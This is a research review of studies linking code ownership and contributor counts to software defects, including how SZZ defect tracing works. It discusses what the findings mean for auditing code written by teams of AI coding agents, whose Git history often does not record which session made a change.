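# Code ownership research and defects in code written by teams of AI agents: what transfers, and what it means for audits

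## How code ownership and defects are measured, and how agent teams write code

Code ownership is the degree to which one person is responsible for a piece of code and knows it well. Since about 2000, researchers have asked whether code that many people have changed has more defects than code written mostly by one person. Teams of AI agents now write code too, including research code, which produces a number or a figure rather than a running service. This raises the question of whether an auditor should trust a file less if ten agents changed it. An audit is a planned check of finished code by someone who didn't write it. Auditors have limited time and must choose which files to read closely and which to skim, so a warning sign that anyone could compute from the project's records in a few minutes would be very useful. Whether the number of authors is such a sign depends on how researchers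 count authors and defects, and on how agents come to change a file.

### Contributors and their shares

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, now usually Git, which records each change as a commit with a date, a message and the name of an author. Ownership studies use these commits to add up each author's changes to each module. A module is the unit of code under study, which can be a file, a directory, a package of related files or a compiled binary (the form of a program that a computer runs). A contributor to a module is anyone who made at least one commit that changed it.

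The usual measures go back to 2011, when Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. A contributor's share is the weight of that person's changes to a module divided by the weight of everybody's changes to it. The largest share in the module is its ownership share. People with more than 5% of the changes are major contributors and the others are minor contributors. (Sources differ on a share of exactly 5%, which Software Archeology @ RIT's *Week 8 Status* (2015) treats as major and later formulas treat as minor.)

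Suppose six people made 100 changes to a module, split 60, 25, 9, 3, 2 and 1. The ownership share is 60%. With a threshold of 5%, the people with 60, 25 and 9 changes are major contributors, and the other three are minor. With a threshold of 10%, the person with nine changes would also be minor. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, reports that Bird and colleagues tried thresholds from 2% to 10% and got similar results, so for Windows at least, the exact threshold makes little difference. The threshold matters more in small modules. At 5%, a file with fewer than twenty recorded changes cannot have a minor contributor, because a single change is more than 5% of the total.

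Ownership figures also depend on how contributions are weighed and over what period. Bird and colleagues weighed a contribution by the number of files it touched. In an example from *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015), a programmer who modifies three files of a module and later five more has a weight of eight. Counting lines instead may turn someone who added 5,000 lines in a single commit from a minor contributor into the main owner. Someone who wrote most of a module years ago and hasn't touched it since owns it over the whole history, but isn't even a contributor over the latest release. Churn is the amount a module changed in a period, in lines or in number of changes, no matter who made them.

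How useful an ownership measurement is depends on the size of the module measured, and auditors want to know about files. *Don't Touch My Code!* studied binaries. A later replication, *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, argues that advice about units this large is usually impossible to act on, because nobody can reorganize a program's binaries around their owners without breaking its architecture.

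All of these shares are proxies for how well a person knew the code when they changed it, which no version history records.

### Counting defects

A defect is a fault in the code, and researchers can count only the defects that somebody has found. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, distinguish faults, which developers find while building the software and which might never have caused trouble, from failures, which appear in operation. They warn that a module nobody tests or uses will show neither, and this limitation applies to every method below.

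The most common way to measure defects is to count fixes. A program searches the commit messages for the numbers of reports in the project's issue tracker, the database where users and developers file problems. It then checks that the report and the commit belong together, for instance by looking at whether the report was closed as fixed or was assigned to the commit's author. Every file that the fix changed counts as defective.

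Developers often leave out the issue number, so their fixes go uncounted, and many reports labelled "bug" concern something else. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, manually checked more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects. They found that 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs had led to a new feature, a documentation change or other work that fixed no bug, and that 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, studied the combined effect of both problems in 38 Apache projects. Only about half of the commits that the standard procedure identified as fixes were fixes, and the procedure missed about a fifth of the real ones.

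Because of error rates like these, Foucault and colleagues sorted the commits in their 2015 study by hand. They used only maintenance branches, the copies of a released version on which developers mostly make repairs. That removes most of the false alarms, but the result is still a count of fixes rather than defects. A fix that touches two modules adds one to each module's count, and a commit that repairs two bugs counts as one fix.

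A second method counts the failures that users report after a release. This is closer to what people care about, but the count depends on how much they use the software and how long they have had it. It also misses defects that are still dormant. In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) describe the simplest case, in which a defect enters a file in the first release and nobody fixes it until the third, so anyone who labels the files at the second release marks that file as clean. Their earlier work found that most defects in a project stayed dormant for more than 20% of its releases. Waiting a fixed period before labelling does not solve this problem. Herbold and colleagues found that, with a window of six months after release, the standard procedure missed about two defective files for every one it labelled correctly.

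Nearly all code written by agents is recent, so its defects have had less time to appear. It will look cleaner than it is when compared with human code that is several years old, unless defects are counted over the same length of time after each piece of code was written.

The third method traces a fix back to the change that caused the fault. The standard tool is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It lists the lines that a fix deleted or altered, finds the commit that had last changed each line, and treats those commits as the cause. Its advantage is that it links a defect to a particular change, and so to an author, while the other methods link it only to a file. A fix is a follow-up fix when the change that caused the fault had already been merged.

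But the last person to change a line may not have introduced the bug. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial histories with known bug causes and ran SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. When a fix only adds code, such as a forgotten check, the tools have no old line to trace. In the 14 such histories among the bugs of omission and deletion, no configuration identified any commit. A study that relies on these tools will therefore miss many faults of omission, whoever made them.

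The cause of a defect can also be in a different file from the fix. If someone renames a function and misses one place that calls it, the fix changes that call, and the line's history leads to whoever wrote the call instead of whoever renamed the function. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of the commits that introduced bugs changed none of the files changed by their fixes. Tracing line history can therefore miss faults between modules, which are a concern when several sessions write a program in pieces.

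The tools are getting better. Kondo and colleagues gave an AI coding agent, Claude Code, the repository and the fix for each of 79 real bugs in Java code and let it choose how to search. It mostly read through the commit messages before looking at individual changes. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing answers, it scored 0.771, against 0.696 for the best earlier method. Some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key, and it scored 0.938 on a corrected set.

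### The statistics

Four terms recur in this research.

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same modules, such as by number of contributors and by number of defects. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if modules with more contributors tend to have neither more nor fewer defects. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 files with many authors needed a fix (odds of 20 to 80) and 10 of 100 files with one author did (10 to 90), the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

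Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. If a project has 10 defective files and an auditor who reads 20 files finds 5 of the 10, the audit's precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. Raising one usually lowers the other. When Higo and colleagues let one SZZ tool trace each line two steps further back, its recall rose from 0.669 to 0.771 and its precision fell from 0.765 to 0.518.

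Both figures depend on accurate labels. Herbold and colleagues give the example of 100 files, 25 of them defective, where a faulty labelling procedure marks 50 as defective. A useless method that flags every file then appears to have a precision of 50%, when its true precision is 25%.

Controlling for size means checking whether modules with more contributors still have more defects when compared with modules of similar length. This matters because a long file tends to attract more contributors than a short one and has more room for defects, so the two numbers can rise together even if contributors do no harm. Bird and colleagues fitted a statistical model of failures using size and similar code measures, then added the ownership measures and looked at how much the fit improved. Foucault and colleagues, in their study of Java projects, used a partial correlation, which is a correlation that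 leaves out the part explained by size.

Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured. Fenton and Neil point out that modules with few known faults may have had little testing, and studies rarely have figures for testing effort. A correlation that remains after controlling for size may still reflect a factor that nobody recorded.

### How an agent team works

In this report, an agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop with little human input. One run of an agent is a session. Each session has its own working memory, called the context window, which is lost when the session ends. An agent team is several sessions working on the same codebase, in parallel or one after another.

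The ordinary workflow has a leader and some workers. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the leader session turns the program's specification into a plan that lists the modules, their responsibilities, the functions they offer to each other and their dependencies. The leader then assigns each module to one worker, who owns it. The workers explore the code and write and test their parts in parallel, and the leader puts the results together.

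Each agent on a team has only part of the available information. According to Anthropic's guide *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new teammate gets the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation with the user. The teammate therefore doesn't know what the user told the lead unless the lead includes it in the prompt or someone passes it on later. Teammates can message each other, and most also share a task list, where a task stays locked until any tasks it depends on are complete. The team feature is still experimental and off by default.

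Some agent teams give each worker its own copy of the code, which Git calls a worktree. Workers cannot see what the others are doing, and a manager session merges the finished copies one at a time, running tests before accepting each merge. In other teams, all the workers share a single workspace. This avoids merging, but Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each a separate set of files. Work can also reach the main codebase as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person or another agent reviews before the merge.

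Either way, the pieces of code must agree on their interface, which is what each assumes about the other: names, data formats, units and the order of calls. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the function getUserProfile returns an empty value when the user does not exist. If another session writes code that expects an error message instead, the result can be an integration failure, where each half passes its own tests but the program breaks when they run together.

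### What the version history records

Git records the author of a change and the committer, who entered it into the repository, in separate fields. Subversion, an older system, does not separate the two, so Foucault and colleagues wanted projects on Git for their second study. Neither field has a place for the agent session that produced the change.

An agent normally commits with the Git settings of the person who started it, so Git records that person as the author. Claude Code by default adds a line to the commit message that names the model as co-author, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*. Users can remove this line or, as Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* explains, reword it. Commits made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carried no trace of the agent until early 2026, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026). Some users instead record the agent as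 the author, and *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) gives the settings that enter "Claude Code" as both author and committer.

Ten sessions that one person started may appear in the history as a single contributor with an ownership share of 100%. If four colleagues with different settings had started them, they could appear as four people, one agent or some mixture. Every measure defined above depends on whether the human account, the model or the session counts as the contributor, and an ordinary Git log often doesn't contain enough information to make that choice afterwards. The team's own files don't help much either, because Claude Code deletes the list of team members when the session ends, though the task list stays on the user's machine for a while. To find out how many sessions edited a file, an auditor needs a provenance record, which is a log of the lines each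 session wrote, the instructions it was given and what it had read beforehand. Somebody has to set up that record before the work begins.

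## The view that many minor contributors mean more defects

Most of the evidence that having many authors harms code comes from Microsoft, which can tell which engineer made each change to its products. The best-known study is by Bird and colleagues, on Windows. *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Bacchelli from the University of Zurich, reproduces their statement of the view and much of their data. From their own observations and talks with project managers, Bird and colleagues suspected that a component suffers when many developers make small contributions to it and nobody is the obvious person to ask. They expected "communication breakdowns, misaligned goals, inconsistent interfaces and semantics, all leading to lower quality".

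They also thought the answer would be useful, because a manager can do little about the size of a program but can change the rules on who edits which part. If ownership matters a lot, a company should give each component an owner and watch for changes by people with little experience of it. If it matters little, the company can stop sending every change through owners, who are bottlenecks, and move its engineers around freely.

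### Windows Vista and Windows 7

More than 2,000 developers worked on the two systems, which consist of thousands of binaries. For each binary, Bird's team counted each developer's changes to its source files, excluding branch merges. They then counted the failures recorded before release and in the first six months after it, including only those that developers had thought important enough to fix. They could trace a failure to a binary but not reliably to a source file, so the study cannot show whose lines were at fault.

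Two binaries, labelled A.dll and B.dll, show how widely ownership varied. A.dll had eight contributors, four of them minor, and an ownership share of 49%. B.dll had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and an ownership share of 22%. B.dll had eight times as many failures as A.dll before release and twice as many after. But B.dll was also larger and had changed far more, either of which could explain the difference.

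Across all Vista binaries, the rank correlation between the number of minor contributors and the number of failures was 0.86 before release and 0.70 after it. In Windows 7 it was 0.93 before release. Size, churn and complexity had correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 in the same three comparisons. According to the researchers, no other measure that Microsoft collected correlated more strongly with failures than the number of minor contributors.

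The correlation for Windows 7 after release was much weaker, at 0.25, about the same as for size and lower than for complexity. The researchers say this is because many binaries had no reported failures yet when they did the analysis. That is plausible, but it leaves Vista as the only good measurement of failures users experienced.

They fitted a series of statistical models to separate the effect of ownership from that of size. The table gives the percentage of the variation in failures between binaries that each model accounts for, adjusted downward for models that use more measures.

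| Measures in the model | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, complexity and churn | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| These plus the number of contributors | 40% | 35% | 68% | 21% |
| These plus the number of minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |
| These plus minor contributors, major contributors and ownership share | 50% | 44% | 72% | 22% |

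Adding the number of minor contributors improved the model of Vista's failures before release by 20 points, while adding the total number of contributors improved it by only 14. The number of people with a small share therefore mattered, not only the total. Once the model included minor contributors, the other two ownership measures added one or two points each.

The Windows 7 results are harder to interpret. The original table lists a gain of 35 points from the number of contributors, but 24% to 68% is a gain of 44, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the 68% is right, the total number of contributors did almost as well as the number of minor contributors.

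In units as large as binaries, the number of minor contributors is hard to separate from the total number of contributors. At most 20 people can each make 5% or more of the changes, so a binary with 78 contributors must have at least 58 minor ones.

Bird and colleagues also tested the idea using earlier researchers' methods for predicting failures from records of who changed what. If minor contributors have a lot to do with failures, these methods should get worse without data on minor contributors' changes. When Bird and colleagues removed that data, the predictions got much worse.

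This test is good evidence that minor contributors' changes help to locate failures. It is weaker evidence that the changes caused the failures, because a module that has problems for other reasons may attract many minor contributors. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, the later replication, describes the test as showing that removing low-expertise contributions can improve a system's quality. This is a misreading, because the researchers removed the contributions only from the data they analyzed, not from Windows itself.

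Microsoft's policies favoured strong ownership, so an outsider's change to a Windows binary was an exception. Ownership seems to have a smaller effect on defects where it is looser. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) compared Vista with the programming environment Eclipse and the web browser Firefox. They found that ownership was related to failures in all three, most strongly in Vista and least in Firefox. They suggest that the more a project works in the open-source style, the more team size matters and the less the division of work does. Foucault and colleagues later found that the rule against minor contributors did not generalise to seven open-source Java projects. An agent team whose leader gives each module to one worker has ownership closer to Microsoft's than to Firefox's.

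### Files and directories

Auditors usually choose which files to review, so the most relevant evidence for them is in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015). It studied six releases of four Microsoft products: two of Office, two of the mail server Exchange, and one each of Windows and Office 365. It counted the bug fixes linked to each file and directory during the release cycle, so most of the bugs in the study were ones that developers found before release.

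Files have far fewer contributors than binaries do. In every release, most files had only one or two contributors, and almost three quarters of the files in the Office products had just one. The researchers therefore raised the threshold for a major contributor from 5% to 50%. They called a file weakly owned if nobody had made more than half of its changes.

They also left bug fixes out when they counted contributors, because fixing a bug in a file is poor evidence of owning it. This helps answer a serious objection to the view, that a file may have many contributors because it has many bugs. If ten people each fix one of a file's ten bugs, for example, it will have many authors because it was faulty. The results were very similar with and without the fixes, so this can't be the main explanation. People could still redesign a file because it was troublesome, though, and they would be counted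 as contributors.

The rank correlation between the number of contributors to a file and its number of bugs ranged from 0.25 to 0.49, depending on the release and on whether the researchers included files that had changed only once. The relationship is real but much weaker than in the Windows binaries. Unlike Bird's team, the researchers did not adjust the file figures for code length.

Weakly owned files had, on average, six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. This figure probably overstates the importance of ownership, because it isn't adjusted for the number of changes. A file that changed only once is strongly owned by definition, so the strongly owned group includes all the files that hardly anybody touched, and those files had little opportunity to acquire new bugs.

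For directories, measures based on shares correlated more strongly with bugs. The percentage of a directory's contributors who were minor had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 for the average number of contributors, adjusted for the number of files.

The researchers then trained a model to identify files with at least one bug, using only ownership measures. Its median precision was 0.74 and its median recall was 0.38. In a project with 100 defective files, a model with that precision and recall would flag about 51 files, 38 of them correctly, and miss the other 62 defective ones. For directories, the median precision was 0.76 and the median recall was 0.60. Most of the flags would be correct, but an auditor could not treat an unflagged file as safe. The researchers conclude from the low recall that a lack of ownership cannot explain all the defects.

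Files with many contributors also have many changes, so the model's results might have reflected churn rather than ownership. To check this, the researchers trained a second model on only the number of edits. It did far worse, with a precision of 0.19 and a recall between 0.03 and 0.27, and they conclude that ownership itself explained the first model's performance.

I would expect a stronger result from edit counts than this, given how well churn did in Windows.

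The baseline's precision is exactly 0.19 for all six releases, for both files and directories, which is odd for such different products, and the paper doesn't explain it. The comparison is also uneven, because the ownership model for files could use up to seven measures, while the baseline used only a count of edits. The result shows that the ownership model did better than a simple count of edits in this set-up, but not that it would do better than a good model of size and change history.

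Among the measures compared, the number of contributors ranked first or nearly first in all six releases at separating defective files from clean ones. The number of minor contributors ranked last in three of them. For files, then, the evidence supports counting all contributors more than counting only minor ones.

### Shared on purpose or by accident

The same researchers worked with the Office teams for ten months and interviewed six engineers who knew the code. Office discourages strong ownership and encourages people to move around, but an expert on the relevant area of the code hears about each change and approves it, for instance in code review.

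Weakly owned files were concentrated in a few places, and 90% of directories had none. The engineers had expected many of these files to be weakly owned. Some were passing from one team to another, or another team was restructuring them. Others held code that many features depend on, so several teams had to edit them. The engineers saw little need to change the ownership of such files, except where a poor design forced everyone to edit the same file.

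Other files surprised them because they hadn't known that different groups were editing the same code at the same time. They wanted to find out why before deciding what to do. The researchers suggest that nobody was really responsible for these files, whereas a group had knowingly taken responsibility for the first kind.

If that is right, the number of contributors mixes harmless sharing with harmful neglect, and it would help an auditor to ask the team which files they expected many people to edit. But the only evidence is a handful of interviews. The study doesn't give separate bug counts for intended and unintended sharing, so the files the engineers weren't worried about may have had just as many bugs.

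### Managers and distance

Two other studies of Vista looked at the organisation around the code. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) proposed eight measures of how a binary's authors fit into the company. These include the number of authors who have since left, the level in the management tree of the lowest manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits, and the percentage of edits that came from the owner's part of the company.

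These measures identified failure-prone binaries with significantly higher precision and recall than churn, complexity, test coverage, dependencies or the number of bugs found before release. However, the eight measures include the number of engineers who changed the binary and the number of edits, which is a form of churn. These two have little to do with the company's structure, but they account for part of the result.

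The 2015 replication got a different result for files. It counted how many managers, at three levels of the company, had staff who had changed each file. Across all files, these counts had correlations with bugs of −0.10 to 0.31, mostly weaker than those for individual contributors. The measures differ from Nagappan's, and most files have too few authors to reflect the company's structure.

In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues asked whether distance between developers leads to software failures. Windows Vista's developers worked in 59 buildings in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers expected binaries written by scattered teams to fail more often, because people who never meet talk less, may not know whom to ask and often work in different time zones. They classed a binary as distributed if at least 25% of its changes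 were made outside its owner's location.

Distributed binaries had about 10% more failures after release, but the difference became negligible once the researchers controlled for the number of developers. They also checked whether managers had given the distant teams easier work, and found very little difference in complexity, churn, dependencies or test coverage. *Who?* (2012), a study of Firefox and Eclipse, likewise found that highly distributed components of Firefox had no more defects than others.

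Distance between sites did little harm at Microsoft, but the number of people still mattered. All the sites belonged to one company and had used the same tools and processes for years, so the result may not hold for contractors or separate firms.

### Why minor contributors might do harm

Whether these findings apply to agents depends on what causes the effect, because the cause may be absent from an agent team, or stronger there. The Microsoft researchers propose several causes, and their data provide better evidence about some than others.

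Bird's team begin with the idea that someone who has made few of the changes to a module probably knows it less well, and so makes more mistakes in it. The best support for this is the contrast between minor and major contributors. Each additional person makes coordination harder, whatever their share, so if coordination were the whole problem, having more major contributors should also be associated with more failures. But the correlation between the number of major contributors and failures before release was only 0.26 in Vista and was −0.40 in Windows 7. This is partly because the more people share the work, the harder it is for any of them to reach the 5% share that makes someone a major contributor.

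But nobody measured what the contributors knew. Many of them may have been experts on a neighbouring module. Bacchelli reproduces an example in which a developer fixing media playback in Internet Explorer must also change the media library that the browser uses. That developer is a minor contributor to the library, but may understand how the browser uses it better than the library's owner does. Nagappan's team raise a related worry that when engineers leave, their successors may not know the reasons for a design or an old bug fix.

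A second proposed cause is that nobody is responsible for the code. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* assumes that a main contributor acts as "a human quality guard" who reviews other people's changes and writes tests. An owner can also answer questions. If a lack of responsibility were the main cause, the ownership share should matter a lot, but for Windows it added at most two points to a model that already included the numbers of minor and major contributors. In the 2015 data, files with a higher ownership share tended to have fewer bugs, with correlations of −0.25 to −0.48 across all files. But neither study recorded whether owners reviewed or tested anything, so the claim that they do is an assumption, supported mainly by what the Office engineers said in interviews.

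The third is that people make different assumptions about how the code works. Nagappan and colleagues borrow Fred Brooks's argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the number of people. N engineers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the eight contributors to A.dll form 28 and the 78 contributors to B.dll form 3,003. Any pair that fails to talk may produce code that doesn't fit together.

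Poor communication is the cause with the least direct evidence. The studies counted failures or fixes without sorting them by type, so they cannot show whether binaries with many authors had more mismatches or more mistakes of every sort. The 2009 study comes closest to testing this, because distance makes talking harder, and it found that distance had almost no effect. This is some evidence against poor communication as the main cause, at least in a company with good tools and strong ownership.

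None of these studies changed who owned a module and then counted the defects. The 2015 replication describes a plan to follow product teams that changed their ownership arrangements, which would be a better test than any correlation.

### The advice

Bird and colleagues used their results to recommend policies for changing code and ways to direct resources such as code inspections. The view implies that a change by someone with little history in a module deserves closer review, preferably by someone who knows the module well.

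The 2015 replication gives more cautious advice. It warns against imposing strong ownership everywhere, because people then learn nothing about each other's code. Teams should first find out why a file is weakly owned. If nobody is accountable for it, they should name an owner, who need not make all the changes but should know about them, for example through review. Where that is impossible, they should review changes to the file carefully and use weak ownership to decide where to test. This advice is sensible even if minor contributors cause no defects, because it only requires that weak ownership help predict which files have defects.

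Commercial tools now use the finding. SciTools' *Minor Contributors*, which documents a measure in the code-analysis program Understand, cites Bird's study to support its claim that files with many minor contributors are more prone to bugs. The study applied the 5% threshold to binaries, but Understand applies it to single files, so the count of minor contributors is always zero for files with few commits.

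## The view that size, change history and review matter more

Critics of the ownership findings accept that files with many contributors tend to have more bugs, but they doubt that the number of contributors is the reason. They think long, frequently changed files simply tend to have more contributors and more bugs.

Suppose that in some project one change in 20 introduces a bug, whoever makes it, and one change in ten comes from somebody new to the file. A file with 20 changes will have about two contributors and one bug, and a file with 200 changes will have about 20 contributors and ten bugs. The numbers of contributors and bugs are almost perfectly correlated, even though an extra contributor does no harm. Someone who compared only files with the same number of changes would see no relationship. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here the number of changes,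 drives both numbers.

Adjusting for the number of changes to a file can also hide a real effect of having many contributors. If newcomers make mistakes that others have to fix, some of the changes result from having many contributors, and the adjusted model leaves out that harm. This matters more to a manager deciding whether to restrict who may edit a file than to an auditor, who only needs to know where the bugs are. If the number of contributors doesn't improve predictions based on the number of changes, the auditor can use the number of changes alone.

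### Faults in a telephone switch

Eleven years before the Windows study, Graves, Karr and colleagues compared these explanations in part of a telephone switching system, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*. The code had about 1.5 million lines in 80 modules, and a few hundred developers had changed it roughly 130,000 times. The researchers used records through March 1994 to predict which modules would have the most faults over the next two years, when the company logged more than 1,500 faults. Because the records ended before those two years began, repairs made during that period could not inflate the counts of changes or developers.

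The number of past changes predicted faults much better than the length of the code did, and a module with twice as many changes tended to have about twice as many faults. Once the model included the number of changes and the average age of the code, length added nothing useful. Of two modules with the same number of changes, the one whose changes were a year older tended to have about two-thirds as many faults. The best model gave larger changes more weight and halved each change's weight with every year that passed.

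The researchers had suspected that code would be confused, and therefore faulty, if an unusually large number of developers for its size and age had worked on it. But they found that modules with many developers had no more faults than the model predicted. The result was the same when they divided the number of developers by the number of changes.

This is the clearest result against the ownership view, but the test favoured changes over developers. If modules with more changes also have more developers, fitting a model to changes first attributes any overlap between the two to changes, and developers can only explain what is left. With 80 modules, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Graves's team also counted developers without separating minor from major contributors, so did not test the measure that did best in Windows. Foucault and colleagues cite later work with a similar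 result, in which adding the number of developers to a prediction model made it only slightly more precise.

### Open-source projects

In 2014, Foucault and colleagues repeated the Windows analysis on their seven Java projects, hoping to establish a general "ownership law". They counted only faults found after release. The table gives package-level rank correlations with faults, based on changes since the previous release. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically significant.

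| Project | Size | Minor contributors | Minor contributors, adjusted for size | All contributors | All contributors, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse JDT | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.28* |
| Eclipse PDE | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.14* | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Equinox | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.20* | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Ant | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Camel | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.13* | 0.33 | 0.19 |
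| Log4J | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31* | 0.42 | 0.30* |
| Lucene | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Every ownership correlation fell when the researchers adjusted for size, in most cases by a third or more. In five of the seven projects, size alone correlated with faults more strongly than the number of minor contributors did. In Windows, the number of minor contributors had usually had the stronger correlation.

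In the figures from Foucault's team, the relationship between ownership and faults weakened but did not disappear after adjusting for module length, although the team concluded that none remains in modules of similar size. The number of minor contributors still correlated significantly with faults in three projects, and the number of all contributors did in five. Some projects had too few packages for even a moderate correlation to be significant, which is why 0.19 was significant in Camel but 0.31 was not in Log4J. However, the team adjusted only for length, and also adjusting for the number of changes, which Graves's team found to be the better predictor, might have weakened the relationship further.

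Results were much weaker for single files than for packages. Adjusted for size, the correlation between minor contributors and faults in a file was between 0 and 0.27, partly because most files had no minor contributors and no faults.

The choice of period could reverse the result. In Equinox, a part of Eclipse, packages with a higher ownership share had more faults when the researchers counted changes since the last release (a correlation of 0.60), but fewer when they counted the whole history (−0.49). They don't explain this, but a likely reason is that nobody had changed some packages in the few months since the last release. Those packages have no owner for that period and probably few new faults.

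A year later, Foucault and colleagues studied seven more projects, in six programming languages, using the fixes they had sorted by hand. The first results were more favorable to the ownership view. In every project, modules with more minor contributors had more bug fixes, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.80. Modules with a higher ownership share had fewer, although in two projects the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

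The researchers then examined how much each measure contributes to a model that contains the others. The answer usually depends on the order in which the measures enter the model, because the first is credited with whatever it shares with the rest. So they used a method that tries every order and averages the results, which is a fairer test of the number of contributors than the one on the telephone switch. In each of the seven projects, the most important measure was the number of lines, the number of times developers had changed the module's files, or the number of contributors. The ownership share contributed almost nothing in five projects, and the number of major contributors almost nothing in four.

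Foucault's team left the number of minor contributors out of this comparison because its correlation with the total number of contributors was between 0.90 and nearly 1, so they treated the two as the same measure. Most people who contribute to an open-source project make only a few changes. In these projects, 50% to 79% of developers were not major contributors to any module, whereas most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one. The team also counted minor contributors who were major contributors elsewhere in the project separately from those who weren't. Neither count predicted bugs better than the ordinary measures, so the data don't support the idea that outsiders do more harm than colleagues who know a neighbouring module.

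Some of these projects are small. PHPUnit had only 16 modules, and a model with six measures can fit that few closely by chance, so the PHPUnit results deserve little weight.

The number of contributors did well as a measure. It had the strongest correlation of any measure in two of the seven projects, and came within 0.02 of the strongest in two more. Foucault's results therefore show only that calculating each person's percentage adds little to counting contributors, not that the number of contributors is irrelevant. Microsoft's data on files also supported this. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) likewise recommend adding the number of distinct committers to prediction models based on measures of the code itself. Researchers still disagree about how much the number of contributors adds to a model that includes length and changes.

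### A company with many small contributions

In *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, Koana, Le and colleagues (2024) ran the same kinds of analysis on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure communication software for doctors and dentists. The correlation between the number of minor contributors to a file and its number of bugs was weak, averaging 0.17. They attributed this to the company's practice of assigning a customer's request to a developer who knows that customer, which leads many people to make small changes to the same file.

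The 5% threshold probably contributed too, because it works badly for files with few changes. Raising it to 50% increased the average correlation to 0.47.

Brightsquid can be a misleading example, because only the link between minor contributors and bugs was weak. On average, bugs had a correlation of 0.69 with the total number of contributors, 0.68 with the number of major contributors and −0.63 with the ownership share. These were all stronger than the correlations for length (0.30) and churn (0.39). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no strong link between the total number of developers and bugs. This seems to be a mix-up with the number of modifications to a file, which had a correlation of only 0.28.

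Adjusting for length, churn and complexity made the number of contributors look less important. Across nine projects, these three measures explained an average of 58% of the variation in bugs, and adding the number of contributors raised that to 66%. More than half of the gain came from one project with two developers. Without it, the average gain was under four percentage points, compared with a gain of 14 points for Windows Vista before release. Three of the nine projects had 11 files or fewer, so none of these averages is very reliable.

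### Who wrote the faulty lines

Counting a file's contributors and its bugs does not show who wrote the faulty lines. In *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, Rahman and Devanbu (2011) examined who had contributed to code that developers later repaired. This code was more strongly associated with one developer's work than with contributions from several. They also found that an author's experience with the particular file mattered more than general experience. They advise aiming quality checks at changes made by a single developer with little experience of the file.

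This finding counts against the idea that code usually goes wrong because several people edit the same lines with different assumptions. If it did, the repaired lines should tend to have several authors. Foucault's team take the finding as support for shared ownership and for the open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". On this view, a second person who edits code also reads it and may notice what is wrong.

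But this is compatible with the Windows finding, because a file can have 20 contributors while each of its faulty lines has a single author. A mismatch between two people's code may also look like one person's mistake, because developers can often fix it by changing only one side. The result about experience fits the suspicion of Bird's team that people make more mistakes in code they don't know. On this evidence, the riskiest author is a newcomer to the file whose lines nobody else has worked on. The number of contributors is at best a rough sign that a file has had such an author.

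### Shares of commits and shares of lines

Researchers can also disagree about who owns a file because they count different things. In *Code Ownership*, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) compared the two most common measures in 25 releases of seven open-source systems. The commit-based measure is a developer's share of the commits made to a file while the team was preparing the release. The line-based measure is the share of lines in the released file that the developer was the last to change.

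The two measures barely agreed on who the contributors were. In five of the seven systems, the typical file had no contributor whom both measures identified, and the highest typical overlap was 40%. This is partly because the measures cover different periods. Nobody had changed 19% to 67% of the files while the team was preparing the release, so those files had authors by lines but none by commits. Even for people whom both measures identified, the two shares matched only loosely, with typical correlations of 0.24 to 0.65. Two studies of "ownership" can therefore describe different people.

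Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn then trained models to predict which files would have defects, using six ownership measures and 59 measures of size, complexity, design and change activity. The commit-based ownership share was the most important measure, followed by the number of major contributors by commits. The line-based share ranked sixth. Confounding does not easily explain this result, because the commit-based share ranked above size and change history in the same models.

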